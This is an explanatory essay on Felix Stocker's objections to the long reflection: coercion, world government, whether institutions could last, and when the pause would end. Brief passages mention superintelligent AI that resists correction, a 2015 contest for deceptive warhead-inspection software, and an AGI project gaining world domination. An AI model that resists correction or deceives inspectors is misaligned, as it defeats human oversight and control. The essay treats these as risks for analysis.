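# Felix Stocker's "Reflecting on the Long Reflection": can humanity pause to settle its values, and what would the pause risk?

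## The long reflection and Stocker's case against it

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting from centuries to a million years, in which humanity would work out what is valuable before taking major irreversible steps such as settling other star systems. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord developed the idea between 2018 and 2020. Both helped to start effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find out how to do the most good with the resources they have. In August 2020 Felix Stocker published an essay against the proposal. He doubted that humanity could reach such a period or sustain it, and that the effort would lead to the best future.

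### Moral error and the 2018 interviews

MacAskill set out the idea in two podcast interviews. The first is Wiblin and Harris's *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), an episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. There he began with past moral mistakes. Aristotle was deeply committed to ethics and ahead of his time on many questions, yet he defended slavery because, he argued, some people could not have good things in life without it. Kant was an early advocate of international cooperation, but he also ranked the races by moral worth and thought women had no place in civil society. MacAskill inferred that people today very probably hold some equally bad beliefs with the same confidence. Moral mistakes are also hard to notice. Someone with a false belief about the physical world will sooner or later be surprised by what happens, but a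 false moral belief produces no such surprise, and only further reflection can expose it.

He concluded that people should gather moral information, largely by doing more moral philosophy, and preserve option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until more is known. Extinction would end all such choices, and a civilisation that spread to the stars with an error like Aristotle's in its founding values would lose many of them.

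The long reflection is a state MacAskill wanted society to reach. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing and acquire far more technological power and knowledge. Then perhaps 10 billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. During that time, nobody would travel to the stars or build civilisation in one particular way. MacAskill compared this to a person thinking about their values before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is only one part in 100,000 of that time, equivalent to about 48 minutes of an 80,000-hour career.

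MacAskill also wanted as little lock-in as possible. Lock-in means fixing values, institutions or power so firmly that later generations cannot change them. He would therefore not commit the reflection to any one method of moral philosophy. Its participants would begin with improvements that look good on almost any moral view, such as better knowledge of the world, more empathy and more cooperation. The idea also appealed to him politically, because people who disagree about the ideal future might still all support a period for working it out. If some disagreements outlasted the debate, people could compromise, with part of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary human flourishing and other parts pursuing pure bliss.

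Eight months later, MacAskill raised the figure to perhaps a million years in a second interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018). The interview was about artificial intelligence, and he offered the long reflection as a way to postpone the question of where society ought to be heading. He said it would be reckless to tell obedient AI systems running the economy to figure out what is right and do it, even though he is sympathetic to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks. He preferred that AI systems supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of experience, while people kept the final judgement or handed it over only gradually.

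In the same conversation, MacAskill explained why so much care might be worthwhile. Preference utilitarians want to satisfy people's preferences, and hedonistic utilitarians want people to have good experiences. In practice the two camps now recommend much the same things, because people generally want what makes their lives go better. MacAskill argued that once technology removes most of the limits on what can be built, the ideal world could look quite different on the two views, so a small philosophical error could make the outcome much worse.

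When the interviewer, Lucas Perry, asked how probable the whole sequence was, MacAskill declined to give a number but thought it very unlikely. Billions of people in many nations rarely coordinate so carefully, and the best precedent he could offer was the eradication of smallpox. Stocker's doubts about feasibility therefore start partly from something the idea's author had already conceded.

### Ord's three phases

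Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's future, developed the proposal more fully. Ord recommends that humanity first reach existential security, then undertake the long reflection, and finally achieve its potential.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Ord also includes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia, and he describes all three as ways of getting locked into a bad set of futures. On this definition, a regime that fixed terrible values forever would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. This matters for any plan that relies on powerful institutions to keep humanity safe.

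Existential security is Ord's name for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. The second half of the definition does much of the work, as a numerical example of his shows, which *What is existential security*, a post on the effective altruism movement's online forum, reproduces. If humanity cut the risk to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If it instead reduced the risk by a tenth in each successive century, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be

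(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905.

Security has to come before a long period of thought because even a low risk accumulates over time. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would have about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of getting through a reflection of 10,000 years, and practically no chance of getting through one of a million. Ord does not ask for zero risk, which he considers impossible and perhaps counterproductive to pursue. But he expects security to require major changes to norms and institutions, and Stocker's first objection starts there.

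The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes Ord as saying that the ultimate aim of the second phase is a final answer to the question of which future is best for humanity. In Ord's account, if moral questions have true answers, people would look for the true one. If they do not, people would look for the answer they would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If even convergence proves impossible, they would settle for the future that best reconciles the remaining views. In a later interview, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours asked Ord whether this might end up looking like ordinary politics. He replied that current political debate falls far short of what he had in mind, which is a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years.

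### What people would have to hold back from

MacAskill's first description of the long reflection suggests a general halt, with everyone doing philosophy and nothing else going on. Ord's description doesn't suggest such a halt, and this difference affects how much of Stocker's criticism applies to the idea.

The comments on *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), a Forum collection by the researcher Michael Aird, include the relevant passages of *The Precipice*. Ord writes that people would not need to complete the reflection before moving forward. They would need to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their aim before each bold and potentially irreversible action, by which he means any that could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of humanity's future course. His examples include genetic improvement of human biology and the freedom to adopt a great variety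 of new biological forms. Life and progress in most areas would continue. Ord suggests comparing the reflection to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects ran for centuries alongside everything else people were doing.

Ord also sees a tension in his own principle. He wants humanity to minimise lock-in, but people would have to lock in a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe. His answer is to accept a few constraints to prevent much larger ones, and to make even those few difficult to overturn but not absolute, as a constitution permits amendments but sets a high bar for them.

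In July 2020 a Forum reader, Sanjay, asked Aird how anyone could stop individuals from acting alone during the reflection, and suggested that a totalitarian world government might be able to. Aird answered that the proposal forbids only those actions with long-term effects that people are not yet confident would avoid major, irreversible mistakes. He admitted that he did not think anyone had a detailed answer on how to enforce even this narrower rule. Stocker raised a similar worry about coercion the following month.

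### How long, and at what cost

The proposed lengths differ by a factor of thousands. Ord guesses centuries or more, with a longer wait for decisions such as whether and how to settle other galaxies. Hilary Greaves and colleagues, in the 2019 research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, wrote of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and left open whether humanity is likely to need such a period. *Long reflection*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, gives MacAskill's figure of perhaps a million years and the writer Wei Dai's of thousands or millions. Aird expected it to take less than 10,000 years. These figures reflect how little seems to be lost by delay when the future may last for billions of years, and none of them rests on an estimate of how fast moral philosophy advances.

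Ord's astronomical figures support that impression. Because the universe is expanding, galaxies that a spacefaring civilisation could reach today are moving out of range, but *The Precipice* puts the loss at only about one part in five billion per year. Waiting 10,000 years would forfeit roughly 0.0002% of what is now within reach, and waiting a million years about 0.02%. If the delay improved humanity's choice of aim even slightly, the gain would far outweigh that loss. The calculation leaves out what people living during the wait would give up, and it holds only if they can wait safely.

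Lukas Gloor questioned that second assumption in a 2018 essay that MichaelA quotes at length. Some effective altruists had argued that humanity should focus on avoiding extinction and leave moral philosophy to wiser descendants, who could always decide not to colonise space if that turned out to be best. Gloor objected that this plan works only if careful, open-minded people end up in control, and in those futures most of the terrible outcomes have already been avoided. He expected most future suffering to come from futures where events pass a point of no return before such people have any say. He still gave option value some weight, but he did not think survival alone secures it. He was concerned about what people now call suffering risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale in the future.

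### Stocker's essay

Stocker published *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* on 14 August 2020, five months after Ord's book. It appeared on his own blog, not the EA Forum, though the Forum's wiki cites it. He asked whether humanity could reach a long reflection, whether it could sustain one, and whether the reflection could discover the way to the "optimal" future. He concluded that he was "struggling to see the Long Reflection as anything other than impossible and pointless". The economist Robin Hanson quoted a paragraph of excerpts from the essay in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). The account of Stocker's argument below draws on those excerpts and on an AI-generated abstract in Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography.

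1. The reflection can start only once humanity has eliminated existential risks and, according to the abstract, suffering risks as well. It is doubtful that anyone could do this without first taking momentous and irreversible decisions.
2. Eliminating those risks would also take radically different political structures, perhaps a global government or a single dominant power, and these would be very hard to achieve and sustain.
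3. Many individuals and groups would have to sacrifice short-term gains. Only authoritarian institutions could stop them from acting in their own rational self-interest. The abstract mentions possible harm to individuals and to the environment over 10,000 years.
4. People cannot expect to solve moral philosophy by doing it "in a vacuum". The abstract adds a doubt that any single, objectively best future exists to be found.
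5. If people really could carry on a collective philosophy project for 10,000 years, it is hard to see why they would ever want to stop.

The two halves of Stocker's verdict are independent. A reader might believe that a world authority could maintain a pause for centuries but doubt that philosophers isolated from ordinary life would settle anything, or might have great faith in moral philosophy but no faith that the pause would hold. The essay seems to be mainly a response to MacAskill's 2018 picture of a civilisation absorbed in debate, since its abstract names him and it uses the 10,000-year figure from his first interview. Ord's narrower proposal to restrict irreversible acts is harder to argue against.

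Much of the essay's later visibility came from Hanson, who presented Stocker as an ally and argued that such a pause would need a world government and might never end. The Forum's wiki dates Hanson's post to 20 October 2021, but it lists Stefan Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021), a Forum post that shares Hanson's post, under 3 October. Schubert mentioned Stocker's article in a single line, and the commenters argued mostly about Hanson's vision of the future. The anonymous blogger of *Reading List Preview* found Stocker through Hanson's link the following summer and considered adding both Stocker and Hanson to the list.

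The EA Forum wiki cites Stocker and Hanson together for only one objection, that making humanity safe would almost certainly require the decisions the reflection is supposed to consider first. The entry's edit history shows that an earlier version referred to decisions to be "made" during the reflection, and that an editor later changed "made" to "discussed". The entry does not mention Stocker's doubts about whether humanity could sustain the reflection and what it would find. It does suggest that treating security and reflection as separate stages may be a mistake, because reducing existential risk so often means giving up some option value.

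## Whether humanity could reach the starting point without coercion

Stocker's first objection is about the order of events. With the proposers' own assumptions filled in, it becomes an argument:

1. The long reflection can begin only once humanity has brought existential risk close to zero.
2. Humanity cannot do that without momentous and irreversible decisions, such as creating a global government or accepting a single dominant power.
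3. The purpose of the long reflection is to work out what is valuable before anyone takes momentous and irreversible decisions.
4. Humanity would therefore have to take some of those decisions without the reflection that should have informed them.

The first and third premises come from MacAskill and Ord, so the dispute is over the second. The conclusion leaves open how much damage the early decisions would do. Settling only a few matters would just delay the start of the reflection a little, but settling who holds power and what people may say could leave little to reflect on.

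The second step in Stocker's argument is that only authoritarian institutions could make everyone wait. Each group might prefer a world where everyone waits to one where nobody does, and still do better by moving first. Space makes the temptation unusually large. A self-replicating probe, which builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds, could take over a distant star system and spread from there. Because the universe is expanding and nothing travels faster than light, a fast enough probe would eventually pass beyond the reach of anyone trying to stop it. Even rare defections would add up. If 1,000 groups could launch such a probe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so, there would be about ten launches in 10,000 years.

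This does not yet show that the institutions must be authoritarian, since democracies also restrain self-interest when they collect taxes or fine polluters. Authoritarian rule becomes hard to avoid if enforcement has to be almost perfect, or if much of the population rejects the rules. Whether either condition holds depends on how safe humanity has to be and how many kinds of action it has to prevent.

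### How safe is safe enough

Yannick Mühlhäuser, who collected arguments on both sides during a 2022 research programme, calculated how demanding the starting point could be. Suppose humanity might survive until the last stars burn out, in about 10¹⁴ years, and wants a total risk of catastrophe of no more than 0.1% over that time. When the annual risk *r* is constant and tiny, the total over *T* years is roughly *rT*, so

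*r* ≈ 0.001 / 10¹⁴ = 10⁻¹⁷.

That is one chance in 100 quadrillion per year. Ord said in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) that the risk from natural causes cannot be much higher than about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. If the true risk is near that ceiling, humanity would still face 100 billion times too much risk even if it had abolished war and every dangerous technology.

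The reflection itself would require a much lower level of risk. Keeping the total risk to 0.1% over 10,000 years requires an annual risk of 10⁻⁷, and over a million years 10⁻⁹. Mühlhäuser thought it more realistic to aim for a risk that keeps falling, so that the total stays limited, as in Ord's numerical example. But it would be hard to know that humanity had met any of these targets. Someone in 1500 could not have foreseen that solar flares might cause power cuts, and people today may be just as unable to foresee some dangers. Mühlhäuser suggested reducing the known risks first and then looking for unknown ones through scientific research, which would need care because its discoveries might themselves be dangerous. This research already looks like part of the reflection, but it would have to begin before anyone could confirm that humanity was safe enough to start reflecting.

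The low risk also has to last. Institutions wouldn't provide existential security if any new government could abolish them, but making them impossible to abolish would be a form of lock-in. Mühlhäuser called it a fundamental paradox that humanity might have to risk locking in values in order to preserve its options. He saw a similar conflict between open debate and enforcement. Groups may break away if they expect too much control, or try to disarm dangerous rivals first if they expect too little.

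### Which changes would have to stop

Hanson argued that the necessary control would go well beyond preventing catastrophes. Many small choices are correlated across people and over time, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous effort. For example, millions of households bought cars for their own reasons, cities grew around roads, and undoing the result would now mean rebuilding much of the developed world. Preventing such gradual change for centuries would mean supervising ordinary life, not just watching for a few exceptional events such as nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thought coordination on that scale would deserve the name "world government".

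How far this applies depends on what counts as irreversible. Under Schubert's Forum post, one commenter suggested that a long reflection could permit many changes that are extremely hard to reverse, provided they remain reversible in principle and society keeps seeking the truth. Another replied that reversibility depends on resources and coordination, and that with enough of both, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. A strict definition leaves a short list of forbidden acts. Mühlhäuser's candidates include launching self-replicating probes, sending messages to extraterrestrial civilisations, building superintelligent AI that resists correction, and altering human consciousness in ways people could never undo. An authority could watch for most of these without supervising how everyone lives.

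Ord's examples, genetic improvement and new biological forms, reach further into private life. Families and clinics would make such choices one at a time, for ordinary reasons, and the choices would accumulate as Hanson described. Another commenter argued that if medicine learned to stop ageing, society would have to keep funding research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anything that extended life beyond 120 years, perhaps for millennia. People would die because of such a ban, and few would accept it willingly. Stocker's prediction of coercion is most convincing for cases like this, where breaking the rule brings a large, immediate personal benefit.

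### Whether lighter rules escape the circle

Ord shares much of Stocker's worry about a world state. In *The Precipice*, he writes that a politically uniform world with a single point of control might increase existential risk, through global totalitarianism or by permanently locking in bad values. He guesses that humanity would be safer with the bare minimum of binding international constraints needed to stop actors in one or two countries from endangering everyone's future. The options he considers include small improvements to minor agencies, reform of the UN Security Council, and entirely new institutions.

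Ord counts permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so it cannot be a route to existential security, even if it prevents extinction. But this does not show a better route exists. If Stocker is right that only authoritarian institutions would work, and if nobody could later remove them, then Ord's first phase is impossible by his own definitions.

Ord's proposal for constitution-like rules, difficult but not impossible to overturn, answers the second premise more directly. In the endnotes that MichaelA quotes, Ord suggests a softer commitment as an alternative to a strict budget of total risk for all future centuries. For an option such as deliberate extinction, he suggests delaying people's ability to choose it or requiring a large supermajority. This would guard against a disastrous accident while leaving room for the unlikely discovery that extinction would be for the best. Founding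 an institution on these terms would be momentous but not irreversible, so the second premise would be false.

Ord's soft rules are less secure because a supermajority could repeal them. If the chance of repeal were 1% each century, the chance of a repeal within 10,000 years would be about 63%. A repeal need not be a disaster, since people might have learned something that justified it, but nobody knows how to write rules that only a wise majority can overturn. Making the rules harder to repeal would make humanity safer but would also bring the rules closer to lock-in. The soft rules reduce the circularity considerably, but some of it remains however easy or hard they are to repeal.

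Michael Aird replied to Sanjay that the reflection would forbid only actions not yet known to be safe. This also leaves part of the problem unsolved, because someone has to judge which actions are safe enough and have the power to block the rest. Aird thought that stopping people from making major irreversible mistakes was roughly the same problem as keeping annual existential risk low enough for humanity to last through the reflection. He expected that if humanity reached the reflection, it would probably have found a solution. That may be true, but the solution could be the dominant power that Stocker feared.

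Ord's best answer to the circularity is that some ethical questions may be even more urgent than existential security, and he wants people to explore them while they are still making humanity safe. The design of global institutions could be one of these questions, and people could debate it before creating any institutions, as they debate a new constitution. The early decisions would then rest on some reflection, though less than the long reflection would provide. People would also be debating under pressure, and with the same undiscovered moral errors that led MacAskill to propose the long reflection.

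### Alternatives to a world government

Ord's three phases describe what humanity would do if it could act as a single, well-coordinated agent. He conceded to Wiblin and colleagues that getting anywhere close to this would be "a real challenge" and that people would fight over it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi examined how separate groups might manage it. He worried about an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. After thousands of years, nearly everyone lived by farming.

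Assadi identified three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong defensive advantage, which would let groups ignore their competitors safely. If competition inevitably prevails when all three are absent, then

The probability of an evolutionary future is at least the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given no world government, and that there is no strong defensive advantage given neither a world government nor strong coordination.

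Someone who put these probabilities at 70%, 60% and 80% would have to accept at least a 34% chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi recommends no particular numbers. He wants to show how confident a person must be that at least one of the conditions won't hold in order to dismiss the danger.

A world government could forbid behaviour that competition would otherwise reward. But Assadi warns that moving towards one increases the risk of global tyranny. He quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that such a tyranny might last because its rulers would have no outside world to compare themselves with and could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind a rival.

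Multilateral coordination avoids that danger, and there are real examples of it. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences and assigned numbered fishing locations by lot. Each fisher then moved one location every day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. States have also cooperated to limit CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. These cases count against Stocker's claim that only authoritarian institutions can restrain self-interest. They are a weaker guide to the long reflection, because a fisher who cheats gains only some extra fish and has to face the neighbours the next day. A group that broke the pause to claim a galaxy would gain far more and might never need the others again.

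Better technology might make promises easier to trust. Assadi discusses large deposits that states would forfeit if they broke a treaty, and jointly built robots that would enforce agreements between rivals. As a reason for caution, he cites a 2015 programming contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which asked for inspection software that appeared to work properly but secretly passed fake warheads. The winning program accepted an object containing very little fissile material.

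The line between coordination and world government is also unclear. Assadi holds that global institutions become a world government once they can directly enforce their decisions. By that standard, Ord's binding constraints would amount to a world government with very few powers if they were directly enforceable. Ord and Hanson would then disagree mainly about how many powers such a government needs.

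A strong defensive advantage would do less for the long reflection. Some Andaman Islanders kept their way of life because farming societies could not yet reach them by sea. A reflective society with similar protection could think in peace, but it could not stop its neighbours from taking irreversible steps. A single reflection that binds everyone needs either a world government or very strong coordination. A defensive advantage fits better with an alternative MacAskill mentioned in 2018, in a passage MichaelA quotes. Humanity could divide the universe among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and let them trade. MacAskill expected a fairly good outcome, but worried that many owners would miss the correct moral view, if there is one.

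### Who would be in control at the start

The abstract of Stocker's essay adds suffering risks to the things humanity must eliminate before the long reflection. Gloor objects that leaving moral questions to wiser descendants helps in "precisely the one instance where it is least needed", which shows why eliminating suffering risks is a separate requirement. The same reasoning weakens Aird's reply, because although a humanity that reaches the long reflection has probably solved many of its coordination problems, that doesn't help humanity get there.

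Preventing extinction could make suffering risks worse. Gloor estimated an 80–93% chance that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would only delay the settlement of space. Preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make settlement, and any suffering it brings, 10–20% more likely. He was unsure of the overall effect because survivors of a catastrophe might rebuild with worse politics or values. He also gave some weight to option value, because descendants will know more and there may still be suffering to prevent after a long reflection. But we can infer little from a low risk of extinction about whether the people in control would allow an honest debate.

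*AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a world government that nobody set out to create. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do almost all human work. If the first project to build it controls what its systems obey, and those systems rapidly produce far more capable successors, the project might gain enough power to dominate the world. It could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and take control of resources in space. It would then return power to others only if it chose to. MacAskill and Hadshar call this scenario speculative but do not think current evidence rules it out.

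In this scenario Stocker's global hegemon emerges whether or not anyone wants a long reflection, and the problem is to keep its power from becoming permanent. MacAskill and Hadshar offer several weakly held suggestions. They favour a government-led project over a private one, because a company's chief executive might become a dictator. They want several governments to share control so that the others can resist any member that turns authoritarian, and they would limit membership to democracies. One reason for this limit is that the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to a global body. Another is that only 31% of people in the countries most likely to join approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 64% across the 24 countries surveyed.

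The suggestion closest to the long reflection is to make the arrangement explicitly temporary. Members would agree to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, because people could design a much better world government after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. This is Ord's soft lock-in with a deadline. It would make the early decisions less final, but a project that dominated the world could ignore the deadline. If more governments joined, they could check one another, but fewer outsiders would be strong enough to object, so the safeguard depends on members staying willing to oppose each other.

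In the same month MacAskill proposed a much shorter pause than the 10,000 years he had once imagined. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month when a panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, judged that an explosive acceleration in AI progress was beginning. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, the rights of digital beings and the resources of space. He chose one month because it seemed feasible. A country with a lead of more than a month would keep its lead, and its rivals would have less reason to steal the technology or attack.

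This plan avoids most of Stocker's first objection, since a month's pause is reversible and doesn't require a world government. Delegates might also gain more time by extending the convention or agreeing to postpone particular forms of lock-in, such as a race to claim resources in space. MacAskill acknowledged that the League of Nations and the United Nations had little power to enforce their decisions, but pointed out that narrower agreements, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had worked better. He also considered the objection that the treaties would be unenforceable because the United States would soon hold all the power. He answered that the United States might choose to comply, and that negotiators could build in enforcement, for example by moving later AI development into an international project. That project would need the same protection against permanent control as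 the one he described with Hadshar.

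## Whether the pause could be sustained, and whether it would end

Stocker doubted that the long reflection would last, even if humanity overcame these difficulties and began it. He also doubted that anyone would want to end it if it did last. Protecting against one of these failures tends to make the other more likely.

### How long institutions last

No human institution has lasted 10,000 years. The Long Now Foundation in California is building a mechanical clock to run for that long. Its executive director, Alexander Rose (2019), wrote in *How to Create an Institution That Lasts 10,000 Years* that the machine is, in a way, the easy part and the institution is the hard part. The oldest institutions he mentions are universities, which began about 1,000 years ago, and the Catholic Church, which is almost 2,000 years old. The long reflection would have to last 10,000 years, roughly as long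 as people have been farming and building cities.

Even these examples may be too encouraging, because few people stood to gain much by destroying a brewery, while a ban on settling other galaxies would have more determined opponents.

Rose also looks for strategies in nature. When a manzanita bush dies, its roots send up a ring of new bushes with the same DNA, and some of these rings are 40,000 or 50,000 years old. Similarly, no single organisation would have to survive the whole reflection if each passed its rules to a successor. The danger would come during the handover, because a 20-year gap in enforcement would give someone time to launch a self-replicating probe, whereas a university can close for 20 years and reopen with its purpose intact.

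If the arrangement has a constant chance *p* of breaking down each year, it survives *T* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The yearly chances in this table are illustrative assumptions, not estimates.

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Survives 10 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 37% | practically 0% |
| 0.001% | 99.99% | 90% | 0.005% |
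| 0.0001% | 99.999% | 99% | 37% |

For comparison, an institution with an even chance of surviving each 1,000 years has one chance in 1,024 of surviving 10,000. Humanity would also face the risk of extinction during the pause. If the risks of extinction and breakdown were each 0.01% per year, humanity would have only a 14% chance of avoiding both for 10,000 years. But a breakdown need not be a disaster. If the pause failed after 3,000 years and nobody did anything irreversible, people would still have 3,000 years of thought to build on.

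Advanced AI could make the lower rates in the table more plausible. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that religions and states have lasted for centuries partly because people could copy scriptures and constitutions unchanged. AI might let a regime copy its values and its loyal enforcers just as exactly. Two countries could also build machines to enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both came to regret it. These tools would help sustain a long reflection, but they could also make it impossible to end.

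### Life during the pause

Mühlhäuser reports an objection that it might be unethical to make people live through the long reflection, even if it improves the future as a whole, because they could not do certain things, such as modify their own consciousness in some ways. The reference number he gives is for a paper by Alexey Turchin on wireheading, the direct stimulation of pleasure. But his later reference numbers appear to be one too high, since he cites source 9 on wireheading and lists only eight sources. The objection therefore probably comes from Stocker, which would fit the abstract of his essay, where he mentions harm to individuals.

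If the population stayed at 10 billion and people lived for 80 years, about 1.25 trillion people would live under these limits during a 10,000-year reflection, and most would die before seeing its outcome.

Sanjay, the Forum reader who asked about unilateral action, also worried that the long reflection would make people do work that didn't suit them. Michael Aird replied, in the comments on MichaelA's collection, that neither he nor Ord thinks everyone should work on the reflection's questions. He guessed that MacAskill's 10 billion people might be the interested half of a larger population, or might include people who contribute indirectly by keeping the economy going. MacAskill hoped that humanity would already have solved poverty and other especially bad problems.

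Ord's comparison with the Renaissance suggests that the burden of a pause could be light, but the Renaissance is a poor precedent for restraint. While scholars were recovering ancient texts, Europeans were also conquering the Americas, with irreversible consequences. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, mentions Ord's explanation that he never intended the long reflection as an exact proposal, and calls a 1,000-year freeze on progress untenable.

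Someone content with an ordinary life might therefore hardly notice the rules, while someone who wanted a new kind of body or mind could lose what mattered most to them. A commenter under Hanson's post suggested letting people live for 10,000 years and then decide whether they wanted another million. The people who accepted the limits would then live to see the result, but a population with so few newcomers might be slower to change its mind.

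The abstract also mentions harm to the environment. MacAskill and Moorhouse put humanity's energy use at roughly 0.01% of the sunlight reaching Earth. They calculate that fusion plants producing half as much power as that sunlight would warm the planet by tens of degrees. If energy use grew by 0.1% a year, it would reach that level in about 8,500 years. A society confined to Earth would therefore have to stop increasing its energy use long before the reflection ended, or rely on sunlight that would have warmed the planet anyway. Moving industry into space would avoid the heat but might start the race for resources that the pause is meant to prevent.

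### Why people might never stop

Stocker's question, "why would we ever want to stop?", could just mean that people would enjoy the philosophy. Hanson described how the pause might become permanent. Preventing all major changes except those needed for philosophical discussion would change society's attitudes. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to see it as proper and even ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could then keep it going forever.

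This veto follows from Ord's demand for a lasting consensus, which would stop a temporary majority from committing humanity to a mistake. But the more agreement a decision requires, the fewer people it takes to block it. If 20 groups each had a veto, and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing to move on, the chance that all 20 would agree is only about 12%.

Under Schubert's Forum post, one commenter thought Hanson underestimated how comfortable people are with the status quo. Most of human history was static compared with the period since the Industrial Revolution, and strong political movements still try to slow or reverse change. Another noted that prehistoric technology seems to have barely changed for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. This history makes the pause seem easier to live with, but it also makes Hanson's fear more plausible. Prehistoric people also had no powerful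 technology to give up, so their example is weak evidence about whether a society that had it could resist using it.

If the yearly chance of breakdown stays constant, the pause will eventually end. At 0.0001% per year, it would last a million years on average. To last forever, it would have to keep becoming more stable, which might happen if people grew more attached to it or if AI enforced it. An endless reflection would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition, however content people were, because humanity would permanently lose most of its potential.

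MacAskill still wants both stability and open options. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, his name for a state of the world from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes. His provisional list of what such a state needs includes keeping a wide variety of possible futures open and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its structures. He does not explain there how to balance these aims.

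### Rules for stopping

Mühlhäuser thinks the reflection should end when people become confident in one moral view, or in several compatible ones. He also considers it possible, perhaps even most likely, that they will never reach such confidence. Since delay is very bad according to some value systems, he wants people to make sure in advance that the reflection is temporary, and he considers three ways to do this.

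The simplest way to end the pause would be a fixed time limit. This would reverse Hanson's veto, because anyone who wanted to continue would have to win support for an extension. But Mühlhäuser thinks it is almost impossible to know the right length in advance. A deadline 10,000 years away would also depend on people about 400 generations later, who might see no reason to obey it. If they had come to love the pause, they could change the date.

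Mühlhäuser prefers to measure how much people still change their minds in response to new information and each other's arguments, and to continue the reflection for as long as they do. He would also consider how much technological progress remained and whether people had answered key questions about cosmology and consciousness. This would prevent an arbitrary ending, but people might stop changing their minds because they had become dogmatic. They might also drift from one fashionable view to another forever without learning anything. Groups could manipulate the measure by refusing to be persuaded if they wanted the reflection to end, or by constantly finding new doubts if they didn't.

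The third option is to agree in advance on a compromise that would take effect if people failed to converge. They could divide resources by a set procedure or hand control to a coalition that won under an agreed voting system. This deals best with the veto, because a group that blocked agreement would trigger the compromise instead of prolonging the pause. It would work better with a fixed deadline. But the negotiators would have to decide how to divide the future before reflecting, which brings back some of Stocker's first objection. Any group that liked its guaranteed share would also have less reason to listen to the others.

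### What delay costs

MacAskill called 10,000 years "absolutely nothing" compared with the billions of years humanity might survive. He told Lucas Perry that his view rested partly on the plausible idea that morality has an aggregative component, meaning that benefits to different people add up. If so, a slightly better future for an enormous number of people could outweigh heavy sacrifices by 1.25 trillion people. Someone who thinks each person has claims that a larger total cannot override would be slower to accept this.

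The comparison also assumes that the pause ends. Ord's figures imply that waiting 10,000 years would lose 0.0002% of the reachable galaxies. A one-in-500,000 chance of losing all of them forever would be an equal expected loss, so even a tiny risk that the reflection becomes permanent could matter more than the delay. A Forum commenter also warned that if most existential risks turn out to be local, humanity would be more exposed by staying in one place than by spreading to other star systems.

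Whether these risks are worth taking depends on what would happen without a pause. One Forum commenter agreed with Hanson that the long reflection sounded rather dystopian and might last forever, but still preferred it to AI destroying humanity, competition eroding human values, or vast suffering. The commenter's examples included the world of *The Age of Em*, Hanson's 2016 book about an economy run by software copies of human brains. Hanson replied that this world contained "a great deal that I value", probably more than today's world. He thought even an unconstrained version of it was better than an eternal reflection.

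Another commenter suggested that a century of reflection could lead to a better version of Hanson's future, with constraints on the worst outcomes. Hanson was not confident that constraints chosen this way would improve that future. So the two sides disagreed about what is valuable as well as what would happen.

Another comment in the thread weakens the case for preferring an endless pause. The commenter expected humanity to resolve the dangers of advanced AI within a century or two, whereas Ord's reflection would take several centuries and could begin only once humanity was safe. Extinction by AI would then no longer be the alternative to the pause, though competition and vast suffering still could be, if humanity had become safe from extinction without controlling them.

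### A reflection of years instead of millennia

Many of these problems would shrink if AI could do most of the thinking. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI-assisted reflection might eventually make much more progress in a few years than humans could in 1,000. Will Aldred's *Long Reflection Reading List* (2024) mentions unpublished discussions in which people seriously consider a reflection lasting only weeks. Aldred adds that calendar time is probably not the best measure when many very fast AI systems do most of the work.

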